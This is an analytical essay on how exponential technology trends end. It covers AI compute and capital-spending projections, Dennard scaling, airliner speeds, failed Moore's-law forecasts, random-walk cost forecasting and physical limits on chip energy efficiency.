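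Ord argues that all of these need exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains. In the best-known scaling law for pre-training, the model's prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about -0.05, so halving the error takes 20 doublings of computing power, a millionfold increase. He thinks pre-training is already becoming less effective at making models more useful, partly because developers are short of good text. Reinforcement learning had room to grow about tenfold before it used as much computing power as pre-training, and developers could afford perhaps another tenfold increase after that.

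He expects scaling's boost to AI progress to fall by about half. He predicted "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so strong progress in 2026 would be only weak evidence against his forecast. He also accepts that developers may find new ways to use computing power when the current ones run out. Progress would then be a series of stacked S-curves, as Burg and Ausubel suggested for chip density.

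In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer answers, which cost more to produce each time. But it estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one model needed 43 million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) to solve about 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to fivefold over a full year.

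Epoch AI also questions Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing power to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. Ord took this estimate from the slopes of two OpenAI charts with few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods may have made the slope steeper since. Epoch AI admits that its cost trend might slow, and that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

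Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord is mostly concerned with improving the best models, while Epoch AI's trend measures the cost of matching performance that some model has already reached. Ord's argument matters only indirectly for chip purchases. He does not expect companies to stop scaling, but if extra chips bring smaller gains, investors will have less reason to pay for the next expansion. Falling costs could offset this by making AI affordable for more jobs, as cheaper panels did for solar power, or they could let companies do the same jobs with fewer chips. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly demand responds to price, and neither Ord nor Epoch AI measures that.

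Revenue is probably a better guide. OpenAI published charts in which its computing power and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and suggested that more computing power leads to better products and so to more revenue. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much computing power OpenAI can afford. In that case, purchases of computing power can keep growing at the same pace only while revenue does, or while investors cover the difference.

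### When spending would reach 5 and 10 per cent of US output

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The table extends that growth rate, assuming that US output is $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation.

| Year | Capital spending (trillions) | US output (trillions) | Share |
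|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 | $32.0 | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.28 | $33.6 | 3.8% |
| 2028 | $2.27 | $35.3 | 6.4% |
| 2029 | $4.02 | $37.0 | 10.9% |
| 2030 | $7.12 | $38.9 | 18.3% |

If spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would pass 5 per cent of US output in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and would exceed all US output by 2034. Growth at that rate therefore has to end within a few years, and we can see this without fitting a logistic curve.

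The result hardly depends on the exact limit. The time left until a series reaches a ceiling at a constant growth rate is

years left = ln(ceiling ÷ current level) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Because output grows too, AI spending as a share of output grows by a factor of 1.77/1.05, or 1.69, a year. At that rate, doubling the ceiling from 5 to 10 per cent postpones the date by only 16 months, and a tenfold increase would postpone it by less than four and a half years. For the American railways of 1860 to 1890, which grew by about 6 per cent a year, a tenfold error in the ceiling would have shifted the date by 40 years. A forecaster who knows little about the ceiling for AI spending can therefore still give a useful latest date for the end of the present growth rate.

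It is only a latest date, because spending may slow well before it reaches any such limit. If spending grew by 40 per cent a year from 2026, it would pass 5 per cent of US output in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2032. US output is a point of comparison and not a cap on spending, since the four companies also spend on things other than AI, build in other countries and sell to customers worldwide. Spending 10 per cent is physically possible, but the companies would have to earn the money back. If the $2.27 trillion of equipment and buildings bought in 2028 lasted five years on average, they would need about $450 billion a year from customers just to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity or staff. They would also have to recover the price of what they bought in 2029.

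### Computing power after spending levels off

Suppose spending reaches its limit and then stays constant. Chips keep improving, so the computing power that companies buy each year still grows 1.3-fold.

If spending levelled off, the total computing power in place would at first grow faster than 1.3-fold a year, because each year's purchases would be large compared with everything bought earlier. This calculation assumes that all the spending goes on computing hardware and that nobody retires old machines. Before the limit, spending grows 1.77-fold a year and the computing power each dollar buys grows 1.3-fold, so purchases of computing power and the total in place both grow 2.3-fold. Once spending is constant, the total grows 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the fifth, gradually approaching 1.3-fold. After five years the total is about 7.6 times as large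 as when spending levelled off, compared with 64 times if spending had kept growing.

The 1.3-fold rate might fall after the change, since chip makers also pay for research and new plants out of sales. If half of the improvement in performance per dollar depended on growing production and spending, and that half eventually disappeared, the rate would drop to about 1.14-fold a year, a doubling roughly every five years. Falling chip prices could temporarily offset the slowdown. If strong demand had allowed sellers to double their prices and they had to reverse the increase once spending stopped growing, each dollar would buy twice as much computing power. This one-time gain would equal more than two years of improvement at the 1.3-fold rate.

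## Forecasting the end of an innovation trend

The calculation for computing power after spending levels off assumes that chips keep getting better, but innovation curves can end too. When they do, the next improvement is usually possible but would use too much fuel, produce too much heat or cost too much money. Less often, the curve ends because builders have used up the good sites or everyone already has the product.

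### Airliners since 1958

Large ocean liners travelled at about 35 kilometres an hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 flew at 885 in 1958. The speed of intercontinental travel grew by 5.6 per cent a year over that period, according to IEEE Spectrum. Growth then practically stopped, and the Boeing 787 cruises only a few per cent faster than the 707. At the old growth rate, airliners would have reached 28,000 kilometres an hour, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, by about 2020.

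The 707 already cruised at more than 80 per cent of the speed of sound. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form on the wings and drag rises steeply. Concorde flew faster than sound, carrying passengers at over 2,100 kilometres an hour from 1976 to 2003. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom largely confined supersonic flight to the oceans. The performance frontier rose once more after 1958, but almost no passengers travelled faster as a result.

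Airliners continued to improve in other ways. New jets burned roughly 45 per cent less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2014 than in the late 1960s, a reduction of a little over 1 per cent a year. A 1958 forecast that aircraft would keep getting better would have been correct but of little use to anyone planning for faster travel.

Extrapolating speed records had worked well in the 1950s. Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published on The Technium, describes how in 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft. The curve implied that a vehicle could reach orbital speed within four years. This seemed absurd, but the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The trend in speed ended at different points for rockets and airliners because governments would pay almost any price for rockets, while airlines had to sell tickets.

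### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's clock sends out regular pulses that set the pace of its work. The IBM PC of 1981 ran at about 5 megahertz, or 5 million pulses a second. Processors in 2000 ran at about 2 gigahertz, 400 times as fast, so clock speed had doubled every 2.2 years on average. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, but 20 years later the company's fastest desktop processor reached only 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. If clock speed had kept doubling at the earlier rate, that processor would have run at about 2,000 gigahertz.

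The earlier growth relied on a method that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A transistor uses most of its power when it switches:

power = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge has to move, V is the supply voltage, and f is how often the transistor switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance falls by the same factor, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Dennard's method also reduced the voltage to 0.7 of its former value.

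| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage stays the same | Voltage and clock speed stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With falling voltage, a chip could have twice as many transistors, all running 1.4 times as fast, without getting any hotter. But voltage cannot keep falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and engineers have to lower this threshold to keep transistors fast at a lower supply voltage. However, a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.06 to 0.1 volts taken off the threshold. By the early 2000s, a processor had many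 millions of leaking transistors, and the insulation under their gates had become so thin that electrons were tunnelling through it.

Supply voltages therefore stopped falling at around 1 volt, and the table's middle column describes what chip makers then faced. After four more generations of faster clocks, a 100-watt chip would have given off 1,600 watts. In 2004, Intel cancelled the planned successor to the Pentium 4 and turned to processors with two cores, which are separate computing units on one chip.

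Clock speed grew at close to its old pace until about 2002, so a logistic curve fitted then would have given little warning of the slowdown. The relation between threshold voltage and leakage was a much better guide, because engineers could measure it and calculate how much further the voltage could fall.

The number of transistors per chip kept growing, and designers used them to do more work in parallel. This helps only with work that can be split. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, n cores speed it up by a factor of

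1/(0.1 + 0.9/n)

If a tenth of a program's work can't be split between cores, sixteen cores make it 6.4 times as fast as one core would, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Graphics and AI training suffer much less from this limit, because they repeat the same operations on large blocks of data. In his 2005 talk *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge considered what would happen if hardware levelled off. He thought that simple, large structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits would probably keep improving after other hardware stalled. AI chips, which consist largely of repeated arithmetic units, fit that description quite well.

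Energy efficiency also kept improving. Jonathan Koomey, the critic of the solar forecasts, found that the number of calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. Performance per watt in the leading AI supercomputers has doubled about every 2.4 years since 2019. The machines and measures differ, but the comparison suggests the trend has slowed but not stopped.

Buyers can also end an innovation trend by losing interest in further improvement. Digital cameras gained pixels exponentially until, The Technium argues, the pictures were sharp enough and people began to care more about speed and low-light performance. Vinge proposed a half-serious law under which the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of computing power would then bring the same modest benefit, while falling research productivity made each doubling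 more expensive.

### Forecasts that Moore's law would end

Vinge noted in 2005 that people had been saying for at least ten years that Moore's law would soon end. The Technium collects several such forecasts, some much older.

| Forecast | Expected end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM scientists, 1978 | 1988 | Wrong |
| IBM scientists, 1988 | 1998 | Wrong |
| Gordon Moore | When manufacturing reached 250 nanometres | Wrong: the industry passed this point in 1997 |
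| Len Jelinek, 2009 | After 2014 | Partly right: Intel's next process took about five years instead of two |
| Craig Barrett of Intel, 2009 | 2019 to 2024 at the earliest | Right about shrinking, though it slowed |

Most of these forecasters were experts, and both IBM forecasts placed the end ten years away. Engineers may be able to see the obstacles a decade ahead but not yet the ways around them, which would make the end look about equally far away whenever they made a forecast.

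These failed forecasts don't show that the next one will be wrong. Transistors get closer to atomic size as they shrink, so the same warning was more reasonable in 2009 than in 1978. Kelly's list is also selective, and it suits his argument that the trend is more or less inevitable.

Moore's 1975 forecast did better because he predicted a slowdown instead of a stop and based his forecast on the separate sources of growth. In a speech that year, he also extrapolated the growth in the diameter of silicon wafers to show how ridiculous extended exponentials can be. The curve projected wafers almost two metres across by 2000, whereas the industry reached 300 millimetres.

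### Eleven doublings and a $4 quadrillion factory

The 2000s column comparing chips with railways is easier to grade because it includes numbers. It probably dates from around 2002, since it describes the Internet bubble as recent and gives the size of the world economy as about $30 trillion. In the best case, the 11 doublings left before transistors reached the size of an atom would take perhaps 17 years, or about 18.5 months each, and increase density 2,048-fold.

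The columnist also claimed that tooling costs quadruple with every doubling of density. Eleven quadruplings multiply the cost by 4^11, or about 4.2 million, so a final cost of $4 quadrillion implies a starting cost of about $1 billion per plant, which was on the low side for a leading plant in 2002. After eight doublings, or a little over 12 years, a single plant would have cost $66 trillion, more than twice the world economy of the time, so on these assumptions cost would have stopped the trend well before the size of atoms did.

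Density grew more slowly than in this best case. A Pentium 4 from 2002 had 55 million transistors on 146 square millimetres, and the A13 chip in Apple's 2019 phones had 8.5 billion on about 98. Density therefore rose 230-fold in 17 years, which is 7.8 doublings of 26 months each. The comparison is rough because phone chips tend to be more tightly packed than desktop processors, but the columnist was still right to treat 11 doublings as an upper limit.

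The cost forecast was far too high. *The End of Moore's Law* (Rodney Brooks, 2017) put the cost of a chip plant at about $7 billion. Density had doubled about seven times since 2002, so if the cost had quadrupled each time, as forecast, it would have risen from $1 billion to $16 trillion, more than 2,000 times the actual figure. Rock's law would have given about $13 billion, which is within a factor of two.

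In practice, the cost of a plant rose about 1.3-fold with each doubling of density. A cost forecast that uses 4 instead of 1.3 is about three times too high after one doubling and more than 200,000 times too high after 11. The columnist concluded that growth would have to level off "pretty soon", and growth did slow, but the cost argument was not a good reason to expect that.

### Chip density in 2025 and 2026

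Brooks considered Moore's law to be over by the time he wrote. He compares a digital signal to a pile of sand on a table. A circuit only has to detect whether there is a pile, so engineers can halve it repeatedly without losing the message. After 25 doublings of density, a chip's features are 5,793 times smaller in each direction, and 33.5 million times as many components fit in the same area. In his view, the pile had by then shrunk to a single grain and could not be halved again.

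Manufacturers have continued to increase density since then, but slowly. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. It claims a chip density at least 1.15 times that of the previous process, which entered production about two years earlier. It promises that the next process, planned for 2028, will fit logic circuits at least 1.2 times as densely as the 2-nanometre process. If density increases only 1.2-fold every two and a half years, it will take more than nine years to double.

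Process names such as "2-nanometre" no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. Neighbouring transistors on a 2-nanometre chip are still more than 40 nanometres apart, or about 200 silicon atoms. So there is space left, although using it is getting harder. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chip makers, expects the industry to start stacking transistors in the 2030s. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area without making them smaller, but it also concentrates their heat.

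### Successor technologies

A slowdown in silicon would matter less if another technology took over. Kurzweil's long price-performance curve has passed through five technologies, and he expects a sixth to follow. More generally, the writer Damien Broderick (2012) describes technological history as a series of S-curves, each replacing the last as it flattens. A line through their midpoints can be exponential even though each technology reaches a ceiling.

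An exponential trend can plausibly outlast the individual technologies behind it, because when one reaches diminishing returns, its makers have a strong reason to spend their research money on a replacement. But the trend also depends on when the replacement is ready. Suppose each technology improves performance tenfold and a new one arrives every nine years. Performance then doubles every 2.7 years on average. If the next technology arrives six years late, the average doubling time over that interval lengthens to 4.5 years, and if it never arrives, growth stops.

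Kurzweil's sequence is also easier to see in hindsight, because a chart drawn today leaves out the technologies that looked promising but failed. IBM, for example, spent years developing superconducting computers before it dropped the main project in 1983. A fair test would list every successor people expected at the time and count how many arrived when the old technology needed replacing.

Carl Anderson of IBM provided a small test of this kind in 2009, when he compared computing with railways, cars and aircraft and said that exponential growth always ends. According to The Technium, he also named three technologies that might come next: chips with transistors stacked in layers, optical computers, and accelerators that make existing circuits work faster. Accelerators, which include AI chips, have been a great success. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, but general-purpose optical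 computers have not replaced electronic ones. The two that succeeded are new ways of arranging silicon transistors, so a sixth technology has not yet arrived.

Travel speed shows how extrapolating an exponential trend can fail. A forecaster in 1958 could have drawn a chart much like Kurzweil's, with speed growing exponentially for nearly 60 years as ocean liners gave way to propeller aircraft and then jets. Supersonic aircraft were the obvious next step, but they failed commercially after entering service, and nothing else replaced the jet.

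A dominant technology can also delay its successors. Brooks describes several attempts to build computers on different principles, such as the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine. These failed because conventional processors improved so quickly that they soon overtook the new designs. Rivals should have a better chance once conventional chips improve more slowly, but they may then need years to catch up, and performance could stagnate in the meantime.

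The argument from successors has not produced reliable dates either. Broderick cites an early version, a 1961 magazine article by G. Harry Stine, but calls its projection wildly optimistic and erroneous. The Technium avoids this risk by concluding that Moore's law, "redefined", will never end. Tuomi's objection to shifting definitions applies to that forecast, because no result could count against it.

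### Treating progress as a random walk

Instead of arguing about causes, one can check how well simple extrapolation has worked in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t - 1) + μ + n(t)

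The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage makes a product 10 per cent more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. Forecasters more commonly fit a straight line to log cost and assume that cost will return to the line.

To forecast T years ahead, one estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. The future shocks add up, which contributes K²T to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and extending it for T years multiplies that variance by T². The total is

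variance of forecast error = K²(T + T²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when T exceeds m. So with only five years of data, uncertainty about the trend itself is the main problem for any forecast more than five years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. For each technology, they pretended to be at some date in the past, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and compared the forecast with what happened next. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They corrected for this with one extra parameter, the same for every technology.

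The cost of transistors had a drift of -0.50, a fall of 39 per cent a year, and K was 0.24. With 38 years of data there are 37 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the basic formula gives a standard deviation of

0.24 × √(10 + 100/37) = 0.86

and the correction for runs raises it to 1.15. Two standard deviations, which cover about 95 per cent of outcomes, are then 2.3 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of ten in either direction.

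| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range of about 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 times cheaper | 2.7 to 55 times |
| 10 | 150 times cheaper | 15 to 1,500 times |
| 20 | 22,000 times cheaper | 590 to 820,000 times |

Although these ranges are very wide, the model implies almost no chance that the trend will stop. The chance that transistors would be no cheaper after ten years is below 1 in 10,000, and the chance that they would improve at less than half the old rate is about 2 per cent.

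Those odds are too optimistic because the model assumes that the drift never changes. Annual growth in clock speed, for example, fell from over 30 per cent to about 2 per cent within a few years. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that they do not model such breaks, but they point out that their data include some and that the measured errors reflect them.

The choice of data in "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" probably makes trend breaks look rarer than they are. The paper started with 66 technologies and kept only those that had improved by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse could easily fail this test, yet forecasters need to know about such cases. Nuclear power, whose costs rose, was among the 13 technologies dropped. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they miss the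 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of making many chemicals.

Forecasts more than 11 years ahead slightly overestimate progress on average. This bias would appear if a few trends were ending, but few of the series are long enough to test such forecasts.

Breaks can also speed up progress. According to The Technium, IBM raised the storage density of its hard disks by about 25 per cent a year for decades, a pace that kept its profits high. Around 1990, under pressure from competitors, it set a new target of 60 per cent a year. A forecaster could not have predicted that decision from past shocks. If the industry had met the new target for ten years, a forecast based on the old rate would have been too low by a factor of 12.

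### How far physics allows

One way to estimate when a trend will end is to calculate how long the present growth rate would take to reach the best performance that physics permits. For AI chips, the most useful measure is the number of calculations per unit of energy, because heat and electricity already limit what builders can do. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Real chips need far more because they have to switch reliably and move charge along wires. In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI took these losses into account and estimated that conventional silicon chips could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then.

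Performance per watt in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, reaching the estimated limit, a 200-fold improvement, would take 18 years, so the trend would end in about 2041. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the date moves by about eight years.

The forecast end date depends on which physical limit one uses. In one calculation, transistors shrink until about 2036, when they approach the Compton wavelength of the electron, a length at which quantum effects make the electron's position hard to define. But this length is about 90 times smaller than a silicon atom, so a transistor made of atoms would have to stop shrinking some 13 doublings of density earlier.

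Even a well-chosen physical limit gives only the latest date at which a trend could end. Enthusiasts have run desktop processors at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, but clock speeds leveled off near 4 gigahertz because manufacturers could not remove the heat at a price ordinary customers would pay. Airliner speeds also leveled off below what was physically possible, as Concorde's supersonic flights showed.

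Manufacturers' plans help fill this gap for the next few years. TSMC says its 2028 process will use up to 30 per cent less power than its 2025 one at the same speed. That improves performance per watt by at most 1.15-fold a year, about half the recent growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The other half has to come from better chip designs, shorter number formats and closer links between processors and memory. Shorter formats will run out first, because some AI developers already use only 4 bits. If all these other sources stopped contributing, reaching the 200-fold limit would take about 37 years instead of 18, and the trend would slow long before it came close to the limit.
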